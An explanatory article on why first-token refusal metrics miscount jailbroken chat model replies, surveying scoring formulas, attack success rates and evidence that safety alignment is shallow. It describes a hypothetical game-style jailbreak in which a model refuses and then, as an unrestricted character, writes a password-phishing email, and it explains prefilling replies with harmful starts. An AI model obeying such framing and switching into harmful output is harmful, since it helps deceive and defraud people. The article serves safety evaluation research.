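# Why first-token refusal metrics fail for jailbroken chat models

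## Refusals, jailbreaks and the first output token

Chat models are language models trained to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse requests for harmful help. To measure how reliably a model refuses, researchers send it large numbers of harmful requests and count its refusals. Many researchers check only the first token of each reply, which is the first word or word piece the model produces, and don't generate the rest. A score based only on this token or its probabilities is a first-token refusal metric. These metrics are fast and work fairly well for harmful requests in plain words. They become unreliable with jailbreaks, which are prompts that someone has rewritten or wrapped in other text so that the model will answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

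A metric that checks only the first output token can count a successful jailbreak as a refusal. In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chat model for an email that would trick a colleague into giving away a password, and the model replies, "I cannot help with that." The user then puts the same request inside a game whose rules require the model to answer once as itself and once as a character without restrictions. The model again begins with "I cannot help with that", but then switches to the character and writes the full email. Both replies start with the token "I", so the metric counts two refusals. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) found a real reply of this kind while inspecting their results by hand, and they print it in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*.

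### How a chat model writes a reply

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could follow, called the next-token distribution. In their example, the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the program running the model picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The program generates the whole reply this way, one token at a time, until the model produces a token that marks the end or the reply reaches a length limit.

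Chat messages appear separately on screen, but according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation, the model still receives a chat as a sequence of tokens. The chat template converts the messages into that sequence. It inserts control tokens to show who wrote each message, and for many models it ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The sequence often also includes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software silently places before the user's text, as Jurafsky and Martin note. The first output token is the one the model generates immediately after this sequence.

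Here x is the complete prompt, including the template, and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response. The distribution for the first token is p(y₁ | x), the probability of each candidate given only the prompt. For the token at position t it is p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), so every token already written affects the next one. For example, "that" is very likely after "I cannot help with", while many different words could plausibly follow "I" alone.

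A distribution is not yet a word, and there are two common ways to get from one to the other. Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a set of lecture notes on language processing, sets them side by side. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more adventurous when it is high and closer to greedy decoding when it is low. If a model gives "I" a probability of 0.7 and "Sure" a probability of 0.2, greedy decoding opens with "I" every time, while plain sampling opens with "Sure" in one reply out of five. (Greedy replies are repeatable in principle. On large serving systems small numerical differences can still change them.)

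The decoding method can change whether a model refuses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) sampled new replies, at a very high temperature of 2.0, to prompts that seven models had refused under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies were still coherent refusals. But with ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal. Refusals also vary at lower temperatures. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) put each of its questions on hazardous knowledge to Llama-3.1-8B ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and kept a separate group for questions that the model refused between one and five times. A claim that a model refuses a prompt is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the replies were generated and how many there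 were.

### One pass against several hundred

A model needs only one pass over the prompt to compute the distribution for its first output token. Each further token takes another pass. These later passes need less computation, because the software can store its work on the prompt and process only the newest token, but they have to run one after another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 512 tokens per response when they evaluated refusals, and a person or program then had to read each response. They regard a full greedy response as the most accurate test of refusal, and use the first token as a quicker proxy when they have many prompts or model variants to test.

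Measuring only the first output token makes some experiments feasible that would otherwise take too much compute. Kumar and Ahuja make small changes to a model's internal state while it processes a jailbreak prompt, and look for the few changes that bring the refusal back. One check of their method measured 28,000 such changes (20 for each of 200 jailbreak prompts, at seven depths in the network). Each first-token measurement needs the model's output at only one position. With 512-token responses, the same check could have taken more than 14 million generation steps. Kumar and Ahuja say they would rather compare entire responses, but that doing so would take too much compute.

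Measuring refusal at the first token takes little compute, and there is also a theoretical argument for it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) argue that a chat model without a reasoning stage has to decide whether to refuse before its first response token, because that token is already part of the answer. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought first. The argument seems right for a reply that continues as it starts, but the second reply in the invented pair changes course.

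The pass over the prompt also produces the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction, along which the activations for refused and answered prompts differ. Erasing this direction from the activations lowered refusal rates on harmful requests in the 13 chat models they studied, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests. They chose the direction for each model with the help of a first-token refusal metric, so an error in the metric can affect research on a model's internals as well as published refusal counts.

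### Refusal rate and attack success rate

A refusal, in the full sense, is a response that declines a request and does not fulfil it. A response can contain a refusal and still fulfil the request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, therefore sort responses by how much of the request they fulfil: all of it, a recognisable part of it, or none of it. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Of the 3,200 results, 17% complied fully, 4% in part and 77% not at all. In the remaining 2%, a safety filter blocked the request before any reply appeared. Under their scheme, the second reply in the invented pair counts as full compliance, regardless of its first sentence.

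Studies of jailbreaks use pairs of prompts. The original prompt is a plainly worded harmful request that the model refuses, and the jailbreak prompt is a rewritten or wrapped version of that request. Kumar and Ahuja define a jailbreak prompt by its purpose, which is to get an answer to the original prompt, so a response that isn't a refusal does not by itself mean the jailbreak succeeded.

The refusal rate is the share of responses that a researcher counts as refusals. The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the requested harmful content. Both rates depend on who or what does the counting. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare such rates, notes that jailbreak studies seldom specify what counts as a successful attack.

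Studies also differ in what they count. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common version of the attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one permitted attempt succeeds, not the share of responses that are successes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has an attack success rate of 1% with one attempt per request and about 60% with ninety.

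It is tempting to treat the two rates as complements and to read a refusal rate of 70% as an attack success rate of 30%. Even with one response per request, this holds only if every response is either a refusal or a success and none is both. Suppose that 100 jailbreak prompts yield 60 plain refusals, 25 harmful answers without any refusal, 10 replies that neither refuse nor help, and 5 that refuse first and then deliver. Suppose also that the researcher counts refusals by phrase matching, that is, by looking for a listed phrase such as "I cannot" anywhere in the response. The refusal rate is 65% and the attack success rate is 30%, which makes 95%. In general:

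refusal rate + attack success rate = 1 − (share that is neither) + (share that is both)

The two rates can also add up to 100% by accident, when the shares on the right happen to be equal, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual labels are correct. These shares are not always small. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed one model's 50 final responses to an attack that translates requests into less common languages, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

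### Token, phrase and response

Much of the confusion about first-token metrics comes from treating the opening token, the opening phrase and the whole response as interchangeable. In the invented pair, the opening token is "I" and the opening phrase is "I cannot help with that". The whole response runs to the end of the output and, in the jailbroken case, includes the email.

Even a short refusal phrase can span several tokens. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study of how training data shapes refusals, shows that Llama-3.2-3B splits "I can't" into three tokens. The first is "I", and the third depends on the kind of apostrophe. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 responses, but that figure does not apply to "I" alone, which can also begin "I can", "I would be glad to" or a story with a first-person narrator. Howard and colleagues' software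 for detecting refusals early treats "I" as compatible with a refusal but not as confirmation of one, so it continues generating and checking.

The phrases models use to refuse change from one generation to the next. Li and colleagues found an apology in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% of refusals by models from early 2026. A list of phrases built around "I'm sorry" would have become much less reliable over that time. Matching even a current phrase also doesn't show what the model writes after it.

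Determining whether a full response refuses or complies requires a judge, which is a model or trained classifier that labels responses as refusals, as compliance or as harmful. The judge can only label the text that the experiment generated. Howard and colleagues stop generating at 128 tokens and Arditi and colleagues at 512. Epifantsev and colleagues stop at 256 and match phrases instead of using a judge. With a 128-token limit, a reply that switched from refusing to complying at its 150th token would look like an ordinary refusal.

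## How refusal is scored from the first token

A first-token refusal metric computes a score from p(y₁ | x), the model's distribution over the first token of its response. Researchers use several scoring rules, and the same distribution can count as a refusal under one rule but not another.

The table below gives invented probabilities for one pair of prompts. The last row is the total probability of all other tokens, which number in the tens of thousands in a real model.

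| Opening token | Original prompt | Jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| "Here" | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| all others | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Under greedy decoding both replies open with "I". Under sampling, the reply to the jailbreak prompt opens with something else almost half the time.

### The probability of a refusal token

Arditi and colleagues start from the observation that each chat model opens most of its refusals with a few characteristic phrases. They collect the tokens that begin those phrases into a refusal token set R, and add up the probabilities of its members:

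P_refusal = Σ p(t), summed over the tokens t in R

They then take the log-odds of this sum, using natural logarithms:

refusal metric = ln [P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal)]

If R contains only "I", the original prompt in the table has a P_refusal of 0.92 and a score of ln(0.92 / 0.08), or 2.44. The jailbreak prompt scores 0.20. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. Log-odds also spread out probabilities near 0 and 1, where most plainly worded prompts fall. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 have log-odds of 4.60 and 6.91.

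The sets are very small:

| Model family | Refusal token set | Phrases that these tokens open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | "I", "As" | "I'm sorry", "As an AI" |
| Gemma | "I" | "I cannot" |
| Yi | "I" | "I'm sorry" |
| Llama 2 | "I" | "I cannot" |
| Llama 3 | "I" | "I cannot" |

A researcher still has to look up the token ID for each model family, because the ID for "I" differs (40 in Llama 3, 306 in Llama 2).

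For Gemma 2B, Arditi and colleagues averaged the first-token probabilities over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and found that a score based on "I" alone separated the two groups. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue agents, repeats the measurement on Llama-3 8B. "I" had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless ones, the top token was "Here" at 0.26, so "I" must have averaged less than that. Both studies took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as writing a speech or correcting a sentence. Few of these call for a first-person answer, which makes "I" look like a more reliable sign of refusal than it would be among requests for opinions or stories.

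Arditi and colleagues put the cut-off at zero and use the metric partly to filter prompts. They drop harmful prompts that score below zero from their validation and test data, and harmless prompts that score above it. This is a sensible way to get one set of prompts that the model refuses and another that it answers, but any error in the metric carries over into the data. For example, the filter drops a harmful prompt that the model refuses with "Unfortunately", because it scores below zero, and keeps one that the model answers with "I can explain how".

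The refusal metric is also used to choose a refusal direction. The procedure produces a candidate direction for every layer at each of several token positions, so a 32-layer model has well over a hundred candidates. These are compared by their average refusal metric on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. With first-token scoring, the selection took about an hour even for the largest models, which have around 70 billion parameters. One condition is that adding the direction to the model's activations must raise the average score on harmless prompts above zero. The chosen direction for Llama-3 8B reached 7.68, which corresponds to a probability of 99.95% on "I". The one for Llama-3 70B also passed, with a score of 0.126, or about 53%.

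Averaging log-odds can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.9999 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. The log-odds are 9.21 and −2.94, and their average is 3.13. This is well above the cut-off, even though the model would probably refuse only one of the two prompts.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) extends the same formula to models that take images as well as text, and to refusals of questions that fall outside a scope chosen by the developer but may be harmless. Its refusal token set includes "Sorry" and "I". The paper also reports a refusal rate, but uses the log-odds to show smaller shifts in the model's tendency to refuse, which a yes-or-no count would miss.

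In November 2026, Epifantsev and colleagues used the probability of a single proxy token, such as "I", to track refusal through the layers of a network. They estimated the next-token distribution at each layer with a tuned lens, a small trained translator that converts a layer's activations into a prediction of the final output. For open-ended questions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the proxy's probability rose gradually from around layer 11, and it rose further for questions the model mostly refused than for those it never refused. This result gives the proxy some independent support, because they grouped the questions by matching phrases in sampled replies, not by the opening token.

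Users of the metric acknowledge that the token list is a weakness. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which proposes another way to predict the type of response from a single generation step, describes the summed probability as an efficient proxy but objects that someone has to write the list by hand. It also describes a workaround from Jain and colleagues, who train a model to begin its refusals with a special token. Because that token has no other use, its probability is much easier to interpret than that of "I". But the method works only for models trained this way, and most chat models aren't.

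### The probability of a whole phrase

Another way to reduce the ambiguity of "I" is to score a longer opening. This still requires no generation. The researcher appends the phrase to the prompt, runs the model once, and multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each token of the phrase in turn:

P(phrase | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the logarithm of this probability for "I can't". On a balanced validation sample, this three-token score reached an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is therefore informative about refusal in general but rather unreliable for any single prompt.

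*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares refusals across languages by adding up the probabilities of a list of phrases that includes "I'm sorry" and the Swahili "Samahani". The paper points out that this sum favours short phrases. If a model gives every token of a phrase a probability of 0.8, a two-token phrase has a probability of 0.64 and a five-token phrase only 0.33. Since tokenizers split some languages into more pieces than others, a model could appear to refuse less in one language only because apologies in that language take more tokens. The paper's second metric takes the logarithm of each phrase's probability, divides it by the number of tokens, and keeps the highest result. Both phrases in the example then score −0.22.

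These scores also use the probabilities of a few tokens after the first, so they are not strictly first-token refusal metrics. But they are based on the same idea and also leave out everything after the opening phrase.

### Refusal tokens against compliance tokens

The log-odds metric compares the refusal tokens with the entire rest of the vocabulary. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compare them with a second list, C, of tokens that tend to open a helpful answer. Their score uses logits, the raw scores that the model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. With z(t) for the logit of token t:

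score = ln Σ exp z(r) − ln Σ exp z(c), with r running over R and c over C

To turn logits into probabilities, the model divides every exp z(t) by the same total, and this total cancels out in the subtraction. At the model's final output the score is therefore just the logarithm of the refusal tokens' probability divided by the compliance tokens' probability. The two lists are:

- Refusal: "I", "Sorry", "sorry", "cannot", "can't", "unable", "apologize", "won't"
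- Compliance: "Sure", "sure", "Here", "here", "First", "To", "Step", "Let's"

If the listed tokens missing from the table have negligible probabilities, the original prompt in the invented pair scores ln(0.94 / 0.04) ≈ 3.16, and the jailbreak prompt scores ln(0.56 / 0.34) ≈ 0.50.

These values look similar to the log-odds, but the two metrics diverge when a reply is likely to open with a token from neither list. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and the model gives "Once" a probability of 0.93, "I" 0.06 and "Sure" 0.01. The log-odds of "I" are −2.75, which indicates that the model will not refuse, but the contrast is ln 6, or 1.79, which indicates that it will. The contrast compares only "I" with "Sure" and leaves out "Once", the most likely first token.

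Weng and colleagues use the same two lists for every model. This makes scores easier to compare across their 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but it also means the lists fit no model exactly. Words such as "cannot" and "unable" usually come second or later in a refusal, so they add little to a score for the opening token.

To test how much the choice of lists matters, Weng and colleagues repeated several analyses on three models with other lists. One used only "I" on the refusal side, in the style of Arditi and colleagues. For two more, they counted tokens among the first eight of each reply to find those that best distinguished refusals from answers, then kept the top three or top eight for each model. "I" was among the top three refusal tokens in all three models. The top three also included "instructions" for Qwen3-8B and "or" for Qwen3-14B, which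 nobody would have listed by hand and which would hardly ever open a reply.

The main conclusions held when the token lists changed. Weng and colleagues had found that training a base model to follow instructions makes its MLP modules, the parts of the network that process each token position separately, contribute more to refusal. This was true in all 12 combinations of model and list. The effect sizes did change. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, the MLP contribution at the start of the answer was 18.72 with the original lists, 21.91 with the top three tokens and 12.32 with the top eight. A comparison within one study can be fairly robust to the choice of tokens, but absolute scores from studies with different lists are not comparable. The test covers only the choice of list, so it can't show whether a score at the start of the answer matches the rest of the response.

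### Comparison with the reply to the original prompt

Kumar and Ahuja's study of jailbreak pairs uses the start of the model's reply to the original prompt, rather than a general list of refusal tokens, as a reference for what a refusal of that particular request looks like. Let P be the opening-token distribution for the original prompt, and Q the distribution for the jailbreak prompt, with or without some change to the model's internal state.

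The simplest comparison is top-token match, which checks whether the most probable token is the same in P and Q:

match = 1 if argmax P = argmax Q, and 0 otherwise

In the invented pair, the top token is "I" both times, so the result is a match despite the drop from 0.92 to 0.55. A researcher who reads a match as a refusal would count the jailbreak prompt as refused.

A logit difference retains this information. The researcher picks a token a that opens the refusal and a token b that opens an answer, and computes

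z(a) − z(b) = ln [p(a) / p(b)]

With "I" as a and "Sure" as b, the difference is 4.52 for the original prompt and 1.37 for the jailbreak prompt. The opening token of the reply to the jailbreak prompt is the obvious choice for b, but it must differ from a, because otherwise the difference is zero for every distribution.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary:

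D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)], summed over all tokens t

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A vocabulary of two tokens, "I" and "Sure", shows how it works. Say that P is (0.95, 0.05) for the original prompt and Q is (0.55, 0.45) for the jailbreak prompt. Then

D(P ‖ Q) = 0.95 ln (0.95 / 0.55) + 0.05 ln (0.05 / 0.45) ≈ 0.52 − 0.11 = 0.41 nats

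Suppose a researcher then changes something inside the model and Q becomes (0.90, 0.10). The divergence falls to about 0.02 nats, which suggests that the change restored most of the refusal tendency. Top-token match would have shown no effect, because "I" was the most probable token all along. The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping P and Q would change the first result from 0.41 to 0.69, so researchers need to state which distribution comes first.

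For the five rows of the table at the start of this section, D(P ‖ Q) is about 0.37 nats. (The value over the full vocabulary would be at least this large, since combining tokens into one row can only hide differences.)

The divergence can be large even when the model is about to refuse. If the probabilities of "I" and "Sorry" in the original prompt's distribution were swapped, giving "Sorry" 0.92 and "I" 0.02, the model would presumably still refuse, only in different words. Yet the divergence from the reference would be 3.45 nats, more than nine times that of the jailbreak prompt. KL divergence measures how far a distribution is from that of one particular refusal, and it has no natural cut-off like zero for the log-odds.

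Arditi and colleagues also compute a KL divergence between first-token distributions, but they use it to check for side effects. They compare a model's outputs on harmless prompts before and after a change to its activations, and reject candidate directions with an average divergence of 0.1 or more. They use the log-odds to score refusal.

### Asking the model whether it would refuse

The remaining approach replaces the request with a question about it. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, give the model a prompt that contains the user's request and asks whether the model would comply or refuse. The model has to reply with 0 or 1 and nothing else. The researchers read the probability of the option that stands for refusal. Models can favour one digit regardless of its meaning, so they ask twice, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed, and take the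 average:

p_refuse = ½ [p("0" | 0 means refuse) + p("1" | 1 means refuse)]

The probabilities in the invented table don't apply here, because the model receives a different prompt. If the model gave the refusal option a probability of 0.70 in one order and 0.40 in the other, the score would be the average, 0.55, just above the cut-off of 0.5 that Long and colleagues use.

The paper rejects the alternatives because sampling many responses per prompt takes too much compute, and because it is hard to decide which keywords to include when using keyword probabilities. It also states that nobody has validated its method as a measure of the model's internal preferences or probability of refusing.

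Long and colleagues' consistency check gives mixed support. They ranked a range of defences against jailbreaks by how often the model refused harmful requests, once using its answers to the question and once using its generated responses. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 increased it to 0.64. The model tended to choose refusal more often when asked about a request than when responding to it, and defences widened this gap. Because the check compares rankings of defences, the correlation could be high even if many individual prompts had the wrong label. The generated responses are also an imperfect standard, since Long and colleagues identified refusals in them by phrase matching.

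### Inputs, cost and gradients

The next table lists the scores for the invented pair and what each form requires. The entry for the question to the model uses assumed refusal probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 for the original prompt in the two orders.

| Form | Original prompt | Jailbreak prompt | Token list | Reference reply | Differentiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "I" | 2.44 | 0.20 | yes | no | yes |
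| Refusal against compliance tokens | 3.16 | 0.50 | two lists | no | yes |
| Top-token match | (reference) | match | no | yes | no |
| Logit difference, "I" and "Sure" | 4.52 | 1.37 | two tokens | if it supplies the tokens | yes |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.37 | no | yes | yes |
| Question to the model | 0.85 | 0.55 | only "0" and "1" | no | yes |

The log-odds and the contrast take one pass over the prompt. Top-token match and KL divergence take a second pass for the original prompt, but a researcher can store its distribution and reuse it for every jailbreak prompt and every change to the model. The "reference reply" need not be complete, since the calculation uses only its opening-token distribution. The question to the model takes two passes because it is asked in two orders, and a phrase list takes roughly one pass per phrase.

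Besides saving compute, working with probabilities makes the score differentiable, which means that a small change in the model's activations produces a small, calculable change in the score. Software can then estimate how strongly every activation affects the score in a single backward pass. Otherwise, a researcher has to change activations one at a time and measure each result.

The log-odds have an advantage over the plain probability when the model is very likely to refuse. If p is the probability of "I", then p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the logit of "I" increases. That rate is 0.07 when p is 0.92 but only 0.0001 when p is 0.9999, so the gradient almost vanishes. The log-odds of "I" change at a rate of exactly 1 in both cases.

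Top-token match has no useful gradient. In the invented pair, the probability of "I" under the jailbreak prompt could fall well below 0.55, and the match would remain 1 until another token became more likely. A judge's label for a full response has the same problem, because the program picks one token at each step, and small changes in the probabilities often leave the text unchanged. Experiments that rely on gradients would therefore need a score based on token probabilities even if generating responses took no compute.

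## The argument for using the first token

The reasoning behind first-token refusal metrics comes down to four premises:

- P1: A model begins its refusals with only a few different tokens.
- P2: Its other responses rarely begin with those tokens.
- P3: The opening of a response largely settles what follows.
- P4: All of this still holds when the prompt is a jailbreak prompt.

If P1 and P2 are true, the first token identifies the responses that open like refusals. P3 extends this conclusion from the opening to the whole response, and P4 extends it from plainly worded requests to jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues state P1 when they introduce their metric, and their comparison of harmful and harmless instructions supports P2. They use the metric to filter plainly worded prompts and to compare candidate directions, and neither use requires P4. A researcher who scores replies to jailbreak prompts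 by their first token must assume all four premises.

### How much a refusal token proves

Epifantsev and colleagues directly checked P1 and P2. They pooled every reply they had sampled to 3,668 open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with ten replies per question from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen3-8B. They then counted how many refusals and how many other replies began with the tokens they use as a sign of refusal.

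| Model | Refusal tokens | Share of refusals that open with them | Share of other responses that open with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I" | 99.5% of 3,713 | 1.7% of 32,967 |
| Qwen3-8B | "I", "As" | 94.4% of 375 | 0.8% of 28,969 |

These percentages seem to support both premises, but they give the chance of a certain opening for each type of response. A researcher who uses the metric knows the opening and wants the chance that the response is a refusal, which can be calculated from the counts. For Llama, about 3,694 refusals (99.5% of 3,713) and about 560 other responses (1.7% of 32,967) open with "I". A Llama response that opens with "I" is therefore a refusal in about 87% of cases (3,694 out of 4,254). For Qwen, 354 refusals and about 232 other responses have a refusal opening, so only about 60% of the responses with such an opening are refusals.

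This may seem odd, because Qwen's tokens are the more selective of the two. A Qwen refusal is about 118 times as likely to open with one of them as another response is, compared with about 59 times for Llama. The difference is that Qwen refused only 1.3% of the time and Llama 10.1%. Let r be the refusal rate, s the share of refusals that open with a refusal token, and f the share of other responses that do. Then

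share of refusal openings that are refusals = r s / [r s + (1 − r) f]

With Qwen's s and f and Llama's refusal rate, the result would be 93%. With Llama's s and f and a refusal rate of only 1%, it would be 37%. This is a problem for measuring jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak method lowers the refusal rate, r. As r falls, a remaining "I" becomes weaker evidence of a refusal, even if s and f stay the same.

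The absence of a refusal token was much more informative in this data. Only about 19 of some 32,400 Llama responses and 21 of some 28,800 Qwen responses that opened with another token were refusals.

Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", and all of these figures depend on that method. Because these phrases begin with "I", some of the agreement between the two measures is built in. Both measures could miss a refusal worded as "That is not something to share", and both could count a reply as a refusal when it declines and then answers the question in full. The check compares two surface features of the text and doesn't test whether a response contains harmful content.

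Agreement was weaker when a language-model judge labelled the full replies. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* used such labels to obtain its AUROC of 0.764 for "I can't", and found that the phrase had a low probability even for prompts the model refused. The model, the prompts and the score all differ from those of Epifantsev and colleagues, so the gap can't be attributed to the labels alone. It does suggest that the 99.5% figure applies to one setting rather than to refusals in general.

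The questions also matter for P2. Epifantsev and colleagues asked for facts and instructed the model to answer as accurately as possible. Llama's non-refusals most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%), as expected of factual answers. Like the Alpaca instructions, these questions give the model little reason to open an answer with "I". *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding refusal directions without looking at output tokens, gives an example of each kind of error. "I can do that! Here's ..." opens with a refusal token but complies, while "Here's why I cannot help..." opens like an answer but refuses. The paper doesn't count how often either error occurs.

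### Openings that differ by model

P1 is a claim about each model separately, and it is almost exactly true of some models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

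Other models are less uniform. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, list the ten most common five-token openings in three models' safe responses to 2,000 harmful prompts:

| Model | Most common opening | Second most common | First word of the ten openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | "I can't accommodate that request." (249) | "I can't fulfill that request." (246) | "I can't" in all ten |
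| Qwen-2.5 | "I'm sorry, but I cannot" (240) | "I'm really sorry, but I" (90) | "I" or "I'm" in all ten |
| Mistral | "It's important to note that" (192) | "I'm an AI and I" (83) | "It's" in three, "I" or "I'm" in seven |

Three of Mistral's top ten openings start with "It's important to", and they account for 316 of the 701 responses that the ten cover. A refusal token set that contains only "I" would miss all 316. The fixed lists that Weng and colleagues use for every model would miss them too, because "It" is on neither the refusal list nor the compliance list.

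The obvious remedy is to add "It" to Mistral's refusal token set, but that would also count answers that begin "It depends" or "It takes about an hour" as refusals. In general, a larger set makes P1 easier to satisfy and P2 harder. The table is also hard to interpret because a safe response need not be a refusal. "It's important to note that" can introduce a cautious answer, and "I'm really sorry to hear", which is in the top ten for both Mistral and Qwen, sounds more like sympathy with a user in distress. Someone would have to read the responses to find out how many are refusals.

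More recent models can also depart from the stock phrases. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) compared judges' labels with a simple check for refusal phrases at the start of the reply. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the judges found a refusal rate of 11.5% and the phrase check only 7.0%, because the model often opens its refusals conversationally. None of these requests were jailbreaks. The phrase check isn't a first-token metric, but a short list of refusal tokens is also likely to miss refusals that open this way.

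### From the opening to the whole response

Starting with "I" does not make a reply a refusal. Howard and colleagues traced ten refusals token by token. In each, "sorry" was the third token and the word that states the refusal, such as "cannot", was the seventh. "I'm sorry, but I cannot" fits this pattern if the tokenizer splits "I'm" in two and counts the comma as a token. A first-token metric scores such a reply six tokens before the refusal is stated, so it depends on P3, the premise that the model will continue as it has started.

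Much of the support for P3 comes from Qi and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had no safety training. They paired the 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and, at every token position in each answer, measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of each chat model and its base model. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment.

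To test the effect of an opening by itself, they also made the base models start their replies with a refusal phrase, let them continue freely, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

| Start of the reply | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| model's own choice | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
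| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that openings matter. Starting replies with "I cannot" cut harmful replies from Llama's base model by about three quarters without any safety training, though about one reply in six was still harmful. Longer, more explicit phrases had a larger effect. Qi and colleagues didn't test "I" alone, which is the only part of the phrase that a first-token metric measures. The chat versions gave no harmful replies after any of these phrases, but this is limited evidence because they gave hardly any without the phrases either (none for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma).

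The finding about shallow training also limits this argument. Since the divergence was small at later positions, a chat model already some way into a harmful answer predicted the next token much as its base model would. Qi and colleagues confirmed this by starting the chat models' replies with part of a harmful answer. As that part became longer, the share of harmful results rose from near zero to more than 50%. So the same training that makes the opening informative does little to stop a model if its reply turns harmful later. P3 holds as long as nothing in the prompt or the reply causes the model to switch between refusing and complying, and a jailbreak prompt may be written to cause that switch.

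Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation of why safety training concentrates on the opening of a reply. A language model, even a base model, tends to continue whatever it has begun. After "I cannot fulfill your", the base model already gives the rest of a refusal a high probability, so safety training changes little there. The usual training loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, and the loss pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first token of its reply, and "request" a probability of 0.98 after "I cannot fulfill your". The push is then 0.95 at the first position and 0.02 at the later one, so most of the learning happens where the refusal starts.

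Lyu and colleagues assume, in the ideal case, that the probability of the next token gets arbitrarily close to 1 after enough tokens. Their measurements support a weaker version. For 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the probability of the next token in the text rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. This happened with both kinds of answer, in Llama-2-7B and in Llama-3.1-8B. They consider values of around 0.5 high for ordinary prose, since several words would often do equally well. That seems right, but a value of 0.5 leaves half the probability for other words, so the model could still start a sentence with "However".

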